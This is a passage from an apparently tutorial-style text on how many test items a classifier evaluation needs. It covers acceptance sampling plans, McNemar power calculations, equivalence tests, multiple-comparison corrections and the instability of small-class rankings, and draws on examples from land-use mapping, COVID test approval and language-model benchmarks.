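
The last two columns of the table show the weakness of zero-error tests, which limit the risk of accepting a bad classifier but not the risk of rejecting a good one. A classifier with a true recall of 97% exceeds a floor of 95%, but it has only a 17% chance of getting 59 items right in a row. Evaluators learn very little from a failure, because five out of six classifiers of that quality would also fail.

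### Plans that allow some errors

Ginevan (1979), in *Testing Land-Use Map Accuracy*, objected to a proposed test for maps made from satellite and aerial images. Mapmakers would check 30 points on the ground and accept the map only if all 30 were right. Ginevan calculated that this test would reject 79% of maps that were 95% accurate and 26% of those that were 99% accurate. Rejecting a good map could be expensive, because someone would then have to recheck and correct it.

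Ginevan's solution came from acceptance sampling, a method that manufacturers use to decide from a sample whether a large batch of goods is of acceptable quality. A plan consists of a number of items n and a maximum number of errors X. A classifier with true recall p passes with probability

Σ C(n, i)(1 − p)ⁱpⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing from i = 0 to X.

If p is the floor, this probability is the risk of accepting a classifier that is no better than the floor, which acceptance samplers call the consumer's risk. If p is the recall of a good classifier, it is the chance that the classifier passes, and the chance that it fails is the producer's risk. For each X, the best plan uses the smallest n that keeps the consumer's risk at or below 5%. A classifier passes exactly when its one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower limit is at or above the floor.

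These are Ginevan's plans for a floor of 90%, with the producer's risks converted to chances of passing.

| Errors allowed | Items | True recall 95% | True recall 97% | True recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% pass | 41% pass | 75% pass |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 60% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 72% | 98% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% | 81% | 99% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 179 | 81% | 99% | over 99.9% |

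All six plans give the same protection against a bad classifier. Plans with more items give a good classifier a better chance of passing, because the score it needs is closer to the floor. The passing score is 100% with 29 items, 96% with 76, and 94% with 179.

To choose a plan, evaluators therefore set the floor, a higher recall at which they would regret failing a classifier, and how often a classifier with that higher recall should pass. They then read down the column for that recall until the chance of passing is high enough. For a classifier with 97% recall to pass a 90% floor at least four times in five, the class needs 76 items. For a classifier with 95% recall, it needs 179.

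At other floors too, the number of items needed depends heavily on the gap between the floor and the good classifier's recall. With a floor of 80%, a classifier with 90% recall has an 81% chance of passing a test of 82 items that allows up to ten errors. With a floor of 95%, a classifier with 99% recall has an 87% chance of passing a test of 124 items that allows up to two errors. If the good classifier's recall is only 97%, a floor of 95% requires about 600 items, as many as the whole example benchmark contains.

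Adding a few items without changing the number of permitted errors makes a test harder to pass. With a floor of 90%, a class of 40 still requires a perfect score, because allowing one error requires 46 items. A classifier with 97% recall passes 30% of the time with 40 items, compared with 41% with 29. With 46 items and one permitted error, it would pass 60% of the time. The benchmark's two classes of 120 permit up to six errors, and the same classifier passes 93% of the time.

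Evaluators have to fix the plan before they see any results. Suppose they test 29 items, find one error, and add 17 more items to switch to the 46-item plan. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk just under 5%, but a classifier with a true recall of 90% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing to 7.2%.

### Thirty patients or 150

Regulators faced the same choice between a fast evaluation and an informative one when they assessed COVID-19 tests. Britain's medicines regulator wanted rapid tests to detect 97% of infected people, with a confidence interval from 93% to 100%. This share, called sensitivity in medicine, is the same as recall. For emergency approval, however, manufacturers had to provide data from only 30 infected and 30 uninfected people. The rules for tests used in international travel required 150 infected and 250 uninfected people, and the World Health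 Organization suggested 250 and 1,000.

*Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity* (Sammut-Powell, Reynard and colleagues, 2022) calculates, for each sample size, the probability that a test's true sensitivity is below 93% when it has just reached 97% in its evaluation. The calculation uses a Beta posterior, with a prior that treats all sensitivities as equally likely.

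| Infected people in the evaluation | Detected | Probability that true sensitivity is below 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 10.5% |
| 50 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 100 | 97 | 7.1% |
| 150 | 146 | 1.7% |
| 250 | 243 | 0.3% |

After a perfect result in 30 people, there was still about a one in ten chance that the test fell short of even the lower limit. For specificity, the share of uninfected people whom the test correctly clears, the target was 99% and the lower limit was 97%. A perfect result in 30 uninfected people left a 39% probability that the true specificity was below 97%.

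Sammut-Powell and colleagues concluded that 90 infected people may be enough to bring the probability for sensitivity below 5%, and that there was little to gain beyond 250. The figure of 90 is partly due to rounding. A test with 90 people has to detect 88 of them, or 97.8%, to reach the 97% target, while a test with 100 people has to detect only 97. This is why the probability is back above 5% at 100. Rounding also explains why 50 people look worse than 30 in the table, since a test can miss one person out of 50 and still reach the target, but can't miss any out of 30.

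They also simulated using each approved test on 5,000 people, with 10,000 repetitions for every evaluation size. When 10% of the people were infected, the share of tests with an observed sensitivity below 93% fell from 10.7% to 2.9% as the evaluation grew from 30 infected people to 150. When 1% were infected, it fell only from 13.5% to 10.7%, because the 5,000 people included only about 50 infected people and the observed sensitivity was often low by chance. A team that checks a classifier again after deployment can likewise mistake chance for poor performance if it judges a rare class on a few dozen new items.

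The 10.5% depends on what is assumed about the tests' sensitivities before the evaluation. If most of the tests that manufacturers submit are poor, more of those that pass with 30 people will have a sensitivity below 93%, and if most are excellent, fewer will. The calculation also assumes that the people in the evaluation resemble those who will later take the test. Larger evaluations also take longer. Sammut-Powell and colleagues estimated from hospital recruitment records that finding 150 infected and 250 uninfected participants could take between 98 and 408 days.

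### Where the rules of thumb come from

Many evaluators skip these calculations and use a fixed number, such as 30 or 50 examples per class. Both numbers have a history in land-use mapping, and the original papers make narrower claims than the rules based on them.

van Genderen and Lock (1977), in *Testing Land-Use Map Accuracy*, proposed the zero-error test that Ginevan criticized. They tabulated the probability of an error-free result for samples of different sizes, mostly in steps of five. They then looked for the smallest sample in which a map at the specified accuracy would have less than about a 5% chance of showing no errors. For an accuracy of 85%, they arrived at 20 points in each land-use category, and for 90% at 30. The exact minimums are 19 and 29.

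Thirty examples per class are enough to show that a classifier's accuracy is above 90%, but only if it gets all of them right. Van Genderen and Lock called 30 a minimum because with fewer points even a perfect result "signifies very little". They did not claim that 30 points measure accuracy well. If the classifier gets 27 of 30 right, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%.

The recommendation of 50 goes back at least to Hay (1979). Hay had helped develop the statistical procedure behind van Genderen and Lock's 30, but *Sampling Designs to Test Land-Use Map Accuracy* is about how closely a sample shows the true error rate. Hay noted that a result of nine correct points out of ten could come from a map with a true accuracy of 85% or 99%. For 45 correct points out of 50, Hay gave a range of 78.6% to 95.7%, the same limits that the Wilson formula gives. Hay concluded that samples below 50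 are an unsatisfactory guide and recommended 50 or 100 points in most cases for each category that needs its own accuracy figure.

Hay did not derive the minimum of 50 examples from a stated margin or floor. With 50 examples, the lower limit for a score of 90% is 11 points below the score. A perfect score supports a floor of 94%, and a score with one error supports a floor of 90%. For important categories, Hay suggested raising the minimum to 100 or 200.

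Researchers often credit the figure of 50 per class to Congalton's *A Review of Assessing the Accuracy of Classifications of Remotely Sensed Data* (1991), which appeared 12 years after Hay's paper. A current textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Accuracy assessment*, still mentions it as a rule of thumb but warns that there are many exceptions.

Most classifier benchmarks count the examples in a class by their true label, but Van Genderen and Lock took their points from the areas that the map assigned to a category, and Hay recommended doing the same. Their method measures precision rather than recall, so a benchmark with 50 true items in a class may have fewer than 50 items for measuring precision.

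For speaker recognition, George Doddington of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed that a test should continue until it has produced at least 30 errors. According to Mansfield and Wayman, evaluators can then be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials give an observed rate of 1%, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.7% to 1.3%.

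The number 30 follows from the standard error. When errors are rare, a count of k errors has a standard error of about √k, or 1/√k as a share of the count. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the relative margin is 1.645/√k, which is 30% for k = 30. Mansfield and Wayman also give 11 errors for a margin of 50%, which matches this formula, and 260 for a margin of 10%, slightly below the formula's 271.

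Doddington's rule suits people who care about how often a classifier fails. A moderation team, for example, may care a great deal whether a classifier misses 1% or 2% of threats, because the second lets through twice as many. The rule also requires far more items than the other two. A classifier with a recall of 90% needs about 300 items in a class to make 30 errors, and one with a recall of 99% needs about 3,000. In the 600-item benchmark, a classifier with 90% recall would make about 12 errors in each of the largest classes. That is just enough for the 50% margin, so the true miss rate could be from about 6% to 15%.

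Mansfield and Wayman warn that the rule of three and the rule of 30 are too optimistic when trials are related, for example when the same person provides several voice samples. The same applies to every formula here that assumes independent items.

### Minimum class counts for common claims

The number of items a class needs depends on the claim. Thirty items can be enough to show that recall exceeds 90% but far too few to tell whether it is closer to 80% or 95%. The counts below apply to one classifier and one class. Comparing two classifiers requires a separate calculation, and claims about many classes at once usually require more items in each. The last column shows how many classes in the 600-item benchmark have enough items.

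| Claim about a class | Minimum class count | Reason | Classes large enough, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is above 80%, after a perfect score | 14 | At 80% recall, a perfect score has a 4.4% chance | 12 |
| Recall is above 90%, after a perfect score | 29 | At 90% recall, a perfect score has a 4.7% chance | 6 |
| Recall is above 95%, after a perfect score | 59 | At 95% recall, a perfect score has a 4.8% chance | 2 |
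| Recall is above 99%, after a perfect score | 299 | At 99% recall, a perfect score has a 4.95% chance | 0 |
| Recall is above 80%, and a classifier with 90% recall will probably pass | 82 | Up to 10 errors; the good classifier passes 81% of the time | 2 |
| Recall is above 90%, and a classifier with 97% recall will probably pass | 76 | Up to 3 errors; the good classifier passes 81% of the time | 2 |
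| Recall is above 90%, and a classifier with 95% recall will probably pass | 179 | Up to 11 errors; the good classifier passes 81% of the time | 0 |
| Recall is about 90%, and at worst 10 points lower | 62 | Lower Wilson limit at 80% | 2 |
| Recall is about 90%, and at worst 5 points lower | 196 | Lower Wilson limit at 85% | 0 |
| Recall is within 10 points of the score, with no prior idea of its value | 97 | Simple formula at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest | 2 |
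| The miss rate is about 10%, give or take 3 points, with 90% confidence | 300 | Doddington's 30 errors | 0 |

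## Detecting a difference between two classifiers on one class

Suppose a moderation team expects a new classifier to raise recall on threats from 80% to 90%. Chance affects both scores, so showing that the new classifier is better usually takes more items than estimating the recall of either one. The number needed also depends on whether the team tests both classifiers on the same items.

A significance test starts by assuming that the two true recalls are equal. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Evaluators call the difference significant if the p-value is no higher than a significance level set in advance, usually 5%. If the true recalls are in fact equal, a valid test at the 5% level will wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time. A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction, while a one-sided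 test can detect one only in a direction chosen beforehand.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test detects with a given power. At 80% power, the test misses a difference of that size one time in five. It can also detect smaller differences, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. It detects a difference 70% as large about half the time.

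### Separate test items for each classifier

If each classifier gets its own n items from the class, the variances of the two scores add up, and the standard error of the difference is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

The difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 SE. Observed differences scatter around the true difference d, and 20% of them fall more than 0.84 SE below it. For 80% power, d therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

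n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d².

Telling a recall of 80% from one of 90% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.01 = 196.2, which rounds up to 197 items per classifier, or 394 in total. A variant of the formula in *Statistical primer* calculates the significance threshold as if the two recalls were equal and gives 199 items per classifier. Telling 85% from 90% takes 683 items per classifier.

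Rare outcomes require even larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analysed eight suites of prompts that developers use to test the safety of AI models. If one model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and an improved one to 0.5%, the power to detect the improvement ranges from 14.9% with a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% with one of 2,100. Reaching 80% power would require about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one.

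The percentages don't rank the suites by quality, because the harm rates are assumed and only the number of prompts differs between suites in the calculation. Kaur also notes that a suite can be too small to compare two models but large enough to put an upper limit on the harm rate of one. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%.

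### The same items for both classifiers

Evaluators normally run both classifiers on the same test set. Each item then has one of four outcomes, which could have these probabilities in the threat example:

| | Old classifier right | Old classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier right | 78% | 12% |
| New classifier wrong | 2% | 8% |

Items that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, add the same amount to both scores. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the other 14% of items, called discordant items, where exactly one classifier is right.

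McNemar's test uses only the discordant items. If the classifiers are equally good, each such item is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. If b items favour the new classifier and c favour the old one, the test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and the difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Let ψ be the share of discordant items. The standard error of the difference is √(ψ/n) if the recalls are equal and √((ψ − d²)/n) if they differ by d. The same reasoning as before gives

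n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²)]²/d².

With ψ = 0.14 and d = 0.10, the result is 107.5, so the class needs 108 items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a simpler formula, with ψ − d² in both places, which gives 103. Both figures are far below the 394 items needed for two separate tests.

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed 14%. Under the limits in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, the discordant share for recalls of 80% and 90% lies between 10% and 26%. At 10%, the new classifier gets right every item that the old one does, and 77 items are enough. At 26%, the two classifiers' errors are unrelated and the class needs 202 items, about as many as each classifier would need in separate tests.

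Evaluators can estimate the discordant share from earlier data. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) compared 144 models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The rate at which two models agreed on the validation data, which developers use before the final test, almost perfectly predicted their rate of agreement on the test data. In a class of ten items, however, one more or one fewer discordant item changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

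In 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the formula for separate test sets. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of multiplying a calculator's sample size for separate tests by one minus the correlation between the models' results. This shortcut gave half the correct number with three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gave 515 items instead of 1,028.

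### Models whose answers vary

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula that also covers models whose answers change from run to run:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/d².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. σ_A² is the average variance of model A's score when it answers the same question repeatedly, and K_A is the number of answers it gives to each question. σ_B² and K_B are the same quantities for model B. For classifiers that never change their answers, both σ² terms are zero and ω² equals ψ − d², so the formula gives Kotawala's 103.

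Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference requires about 969 questions. The calculation assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, no variation between runs, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller uses an ω² of 1/9, but these assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions.

Repeated answers reduce only the variation between runs. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected ω², it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

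### The limit for tiny classes

In small classes, McNemar's test is often used in an exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using z. Suppose m items are discordant and all of them favour the same classifier. If the classifiers were equally good, the probability of such a one-sided result, in either direction, would be

2 × (1/2)ᵐ.

The exact McNemar test uses only the discordant items, which one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If all of them favour the same classifier, the two-sided p-value is 6.25% for five items and 3.1% for six, so significance at the 5% level takes at least six. If one item favours the other classifier, seven against one is not enough (p = 7.0%), but eight against one is (p = 3.9%). If two do, the test requires ten against two. A significant result therefore requires a lead of at least six items, which is 60 percentage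 points in a class of ten.

In most small classes, the new classifier cannot show a significant improvement, however well it performs. If the old classifier gets five of ten items right, the new one can gain at most five, which is too few to be significant. The same is true in a class of 20 if the old classifier gets 15 or more right.

Other versions of the test are less strict. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. For five items against none, this reduces the p-value from 6.25% to 3.1%, which makes the difference significant. With the z formula, four against none is significant, because z is 2.

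Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the McNemar test finds a difference that doesn't exist, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 items. The exact test did so in 2.0% of cases on average, well below the 5% allowed. The mid-p test never exceeded 5%, and the z version reached at most 5.4%. Because the exact test is more conservative, it has less power. It needed an average of 113 items to detect a 15-point difference with 80% power, compared with 104 for mid-p.

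Fagerland and colleagues advise never using the exact test or the continuity-corrected test, a similarly conservative variant of the z version. Both remain in use. For example, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected test otherwise. Mid-p is the better choice for a table of per-class comparisons, while the exact test suits evaluators who must guarantee the 5% limit. Even mid-p requires a lead of at least 50 percentage points in a class of ten.

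### Minimum detectable differences in the 600-item benchmark

The following table assumes independent items that both classifiers label, the exact two-sided test at the 5% level, and 80% power. It covers one comparison planned in advance; testing all 20 classes requires a stricter significance level. In the best case, the weaker classifier is never right where the better one is wrong. The last column assumes that the weaker classifier is right and the better one wrong on 2% of items, as in the threat example.

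| Class count | Smallest observed difference that can be significant | Minimum detectable difference, best case | Minimum detectable difference, 2% of items favour the weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 points | 67 points | 71 points |
| 20 | 30 points | 37 points | 40 points |
| 40 | 15 points | 19 points | 23 points |
| 120 | 5 points | 7 points | 10 points |

With the mid-p test, the 67 points for a class of ten would drop to 58.

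If the old classifier has a recall of 80%, a new one can be at most 20 points better. In 14 of the 20 classes, the test therefore can't reach 80% power for any improvement. In the four classes with 40 examples each, it can reach that power only if the new classifier is almost perfect and makes almost no new mistakes. The test can reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 90% only in the two largest classes.

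Khan and K S (2026), in *PolyRoute*, report this kind of calculation for their own benchmark, which tests how well classifiers route customer messages in 12 languages. It has 322 items, or about 27 per language. For two systems with 25% discordant items, they calculate a minimum detectable difference of 34 points within one language at a 1% significance level, so they don't rank systems by language. Two such systems can differ by at most 25 points, so even the largest possible difference is below that minimum.

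Ranking two models correctly is easier than showing a significant difference between them, because the better model only has to score higher. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well small sets of questions rank models, using the results of 366 language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. With ten randomly chosen questions, two models had to be 20 points apart on the full benchmark for the small test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With about 250 questions, a gap of 2 points or less was enough.

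### Why significant differences are often exaggerated

A test with low power can find a difference only when chance makes it look larger than it is. In a class of 40, the exact test requires an observed difference of at least 15 points for significance. If the true difference is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least half.

A simulation can measure the average exaggeration:

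1. Draw the items of a class at random. Each has a 12% chance of favouring the new classifier, a 2% chance of favouring the old one, and an 86% chance of favouring neither.
2. Apply the exact test and record the observed difference if it is significant.
3. Repeat many times and average the recorded differences.

For classes this small, one can also sum the probabilities of all possible results, which gives the values a very long simulation would approach. The true difference is 10 points in every row.

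| Class count | Share of tests with a significant result | Average difference in those tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 32 points |
| 40 | 20% | 18 points |
| 120 | 83% | 11 points |

A team that reports only significant per-class gains would therefore typically report an 18-point gain for a class with 40 examples, and would probably find a much smaller gain in a new test.

Card and colleagues ran a similar simulation for a whole benchmark. They assumed a true difference of 2 points, where only the new model was right on 6% of items and only the old one on 4%. With 500 items, power was about 25%, and significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1. When power is very low, some significant results even favour the wrong model.

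Their 2020 paper also examined how common such tests were in language-processing research. The smallest dataset in GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tasks, had 147 test examples and an estimated minimum detectable difference of 5.3 points. Papers that claimed a new best result on that dataset reported an average improvement of 1.7 points. Card and colleagues found 57 claims of a new best result across GLUE and estimated that only 46% came from tests with adequate power.

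### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result doesn't show that two classifiers are equally good. When a class has 40 items and the true difference is 10 points, 80% of tests are non-significant. Suppose only the new classifier is right on three of the 40 items, and only the old one is right on one. The observed difference is 5 points, and the exact p-value is 0.625. A rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from −5 to +15 points, so the new classifier could be slightly worse or much better.

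Kotawala makes the same distinction for leaderboards. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the gap between two models was too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power, but the models may still differ.

To show that two classifiers are practically the same, evaluators need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on a margin M, the largest difference that they would consider unimportant. They conclude that the classifiers are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −M and +M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. If the true recalls are equal, 80% power requires approximately

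n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × ψ/M².

With 14% discordant items, detecting a margin of 10 points requires 120 items, the size of the example benchmark's two largest classes. Detecting a margin of 5 points requires 480. In a class of 40, the smallest margin the test can detect with this power is about 17 points.

A team that only needs to know that a new, perhaps cheaper, classifier is not much worse than the old one can use a one-sided test called a non-inferiority test. This requires 87 items for a margin of 10 points or 347 for a margin of 5.

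The formula is unreliable for a class of ten items, and a class that small can establish little about the difference between two classifiers. Even if both classifiers get exactly the same items right and wrong, so that none of the ten is discordant, the true discordant share could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for a zero-error test. The recalls could therefore differ by up to 26 points.

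## Judging many classes at once

When a table reports recall for 20 classes with a 95% confidence interval for each, every interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the intervals are independent, the probability that all 20 contain their true values is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. There is a 64% chance that at least one misses the true value, and readers can't tell which.

With independent test items, per-class recalls are independent, because each class has its own items. When measures are calculated from the same items, their confidence intervals tend to miss the true values together, so the chance that at least one misses grows more slowly with the number of intervals. Yuan and Jiang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, simulated test sets of 500 items and computed six 95% intervals from each, for two measures of three classifiers. All six intervals contained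 the true values in 85% of the simulations, compared with the 74% expected for six independent intervals.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals or tests. For 20 classes, each interval may miss the true value 0.25% of the time instead of 5%. The chance that at least one interval misses can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, 20 × 0.25% = 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) recommends the correction for independent groups, but this bound also holds for overlapping groups.

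The smaller error rate raises z from 1.96 to 3.02, which makes a Wald interval 1.54 times as wide. The table shows how it changes the Wilson interval for a score of 90% and the lower confidence bound for a perfect score.

| Class count | Interval for one class | Interval corrected for 20 classes | Floor after a perfect score, one class | Floor corrected for 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 to 98% | 43 to 99% | 74% | 55% |
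| 20 | 70 to 97% | 56 to 98% | 86% | 74% |
| 40 | 77 to 96% | 68 to 97% | 93% | 86% |
| 120 | 83 to 94% | 79 to 96% | 97.5% | 95% |

For a zero-error test with a floor of 90%, evaluators now need 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, which takes 57 items per class instead of 29. The allowed error rate is 20 times smaller, but the number of items only roughly doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that rate. The stricter threshold affects comparisons of two classifiers more. In a class of ten, the exact McNemar test can reach a p-value of 0.25% or lower only if one classifier gets all ten items right and the other gets all ten wrong.

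Evaluators don't need a correction for a single class they chose before the test. They also don't need one to claim that every class exceeds the floor, provided they make the claim only if all 20 classes pass. If one class is below the floor, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the whole claim has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted. However, requiring every class to pass creates a high risk of failing good classifiers. With 29 items per class and no errors allowed, a classifier with 99% recall in every class has only a 0.3% chance of passing all 20 tests.

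Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni but finds at least as many differences. Evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, the third with 0.05/18 and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and call only the earlier ones significant. The thresholds can rise because, once evaluators accept one difference as real, only the other 19 classes could produce a false finding.

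The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows more errors because it limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among all findings. Evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in position i with i × 0.05/20. They find the last one at or below its threshold and call it and all smaller ones significant. The method is valid for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones.

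Suppose a team compares two classifiers on 20 classes and gets these six smallest p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0120 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 0.0600 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

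Bonferroni finds one significant difference, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg five. (Holm's second threshold is 0.00263 before rounding.)

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team deciding which classes to investigate, since a false lead only creates some extra work. Holm is better for published claims that a classifier improved on particular classes. Bonferroni is the simplest choice for intervals, because Holm's method is designed for tests. Partial pooling, which moves the scores of small classes towards those of the others, is an alternative to all three.

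The number of tests also depends on which classes are compared. Comparing every pair among 20 classes takes 190 tests, while comparing each class with all the others together takes 20. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) chose the second kind of comparison because it needs fewer tests, and they apply Holm's method to it in *meval*, a software package for checking medical classifiers on subgroups of patients. They warn against choosing subgroups to test after looking at the results. A team that looks at all 20 classes and then tests only the one with the largest gap has in effect made all 20 comparisons.

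Published tables sometimes correct the tests for multiple comparisons but not the confidence intervals. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an ordinary 95% Wilson interval for each subgroup and applies Bonferroni only to the p-values. This is reasonable if readers know that the 95% level applies to each interval separately.

### Gaps on a leaderboard

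Rankings of models involve many comparisons too. As part of *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed a published table of nine models' accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The accuracies ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, were not significant.

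All three gaps were close to significance, with the same corrected p-value of 0.065. The other 33 p-values were much smaller, so Holm's method multiplied the smallest of these three by only three. The other two received the same corrected value because the method never gives a larger p-value a smaller corrected value. The formula for separate test sets gives uncorrected p-values between about 0.017 and 0.029, so each gap would be significant on its own.

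Chandrahas had only the total scores, so the analysis treats the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test would probably find more of the gaps significant. But if nine models also had scores for 20 classes, comparing every pair of models on each class would take 720 tests. With a Bonferroni correction, the exact McNemar test would need at least 15 discordant items to reach significance, so a class of ten items could never produce a significant result.

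### Why small classes come first and last

Small classes have the most variable scores, so they tend to fill both ends of a ranking even if the classifier handles every class equally well. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes the same pattern in US counties, where those with the lowest and those with the highest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated.

Wainer also examined fifth-grade reading scores at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest (3% of the total), four times as many as expected if size made no difference. But nine of the 50 worst schools were also among the 50 smallest, and overall there was no apparent relation between size and scores. Someone who looked only at the best schools could conclude that small schools teach better.

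The next table gives the corresponding chances for the 600-item benchmark if the true recall is 90% in every class.

| Class count | Number of classes | Chance that at least one scores 100% | Chance that at least one scores 70% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 97% | 44% |
| 20 | 6 | 54% | 7% |
| 40 | 4 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 120 | 2 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A class with ten examples has the lowest score, alone or tied, about 78% of the time, which can hide a real problem in another class. If one of the largest classes had a true recall of 80%, its score would normally be close to 80%, but there would still be a 44% chance that at least one class with ten examples scored 70% or less.

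*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) simulated a similar problem in which one subgroup of patients was built to be the real failure. Ranking subgroups by the raw gap between two models' performance put that subgroup first in 11.4% of runs, while the paper's proposed index did so in 74.6%.

Evaluators who publish a ranking can give each class a range of possible ranks. *Ranking with Confidence* (Zhang, 2026) computes these ranges from Bonferroni intervals. It places one class above another only if the first class's whole interval is higher. The number of classes placed above a class determines its best possible rank, and the number placed below determines its worst. If every interval contains the true value, every range contains the true rank.

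In the 600-item benchmark, the corrected Wilson interval for seven correct out of ten has an upper limit of 93.5%, and even a perfect score on 120 items has a lower limit of 92.9%. A class of ten that scores 70% could therefore have the highest true recall of all 20 classes, whatever the others scored. Checking whether intervals overlap is stricter than testing each pair directly, and *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) develops shorter ranges of ranks from pairwise comparisons. But ten items provide little information about a class's rank, whatever the method.

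### Reporting the worst class

Some researchers recommend reporting the lowest per-class accuracy alongside the average. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) argues that a generally accurate model can perform unexpectedly badly on particular classes, which one overall number does not reveal. If a classifier has 90% recall in 19 classes and 0% in the twentieth, its macro-averaged recall is still 85.5%. *No One Left Behind* makes a similar argument and adds that rare classes don't necessarily have the lowest accuracy, so an average over the rare classes can't replace a worst-class score.

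*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) measured accuracy on images altered to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy averaged 51% but was only 23% in the worst class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it averaged 28% and was zero in the worst class. Chance can't explain these gaps, because the standard test sets have 1,000 images per class in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Even after a Bonferroni correction for 100 classes, zero correct out of 100 gives an upper limit of about 11% on that class's true accuracy, well below the 28% average.

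With ten items per class, chance alone can produce a poor worst-class score. If every class in the 600-item benchmark has a true recall of 90%, the lowest of the 20 observed recalls is about 74% on average. Adding more small classes would lower that average further, even if the classifier stayed the same.

Other summaries of the weakest classes have related problems. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) averages the k lowest class accuracies, which is steadier than using only the lowest. But the average is still too low, because which classes are included depends partly on bad luck. *No One Left Behind* also recommends the harmonic mean of the recalls, which becomes zero if any class scores zero. A class with three items and a true recall of 70% scores zero 2.7% of the time.

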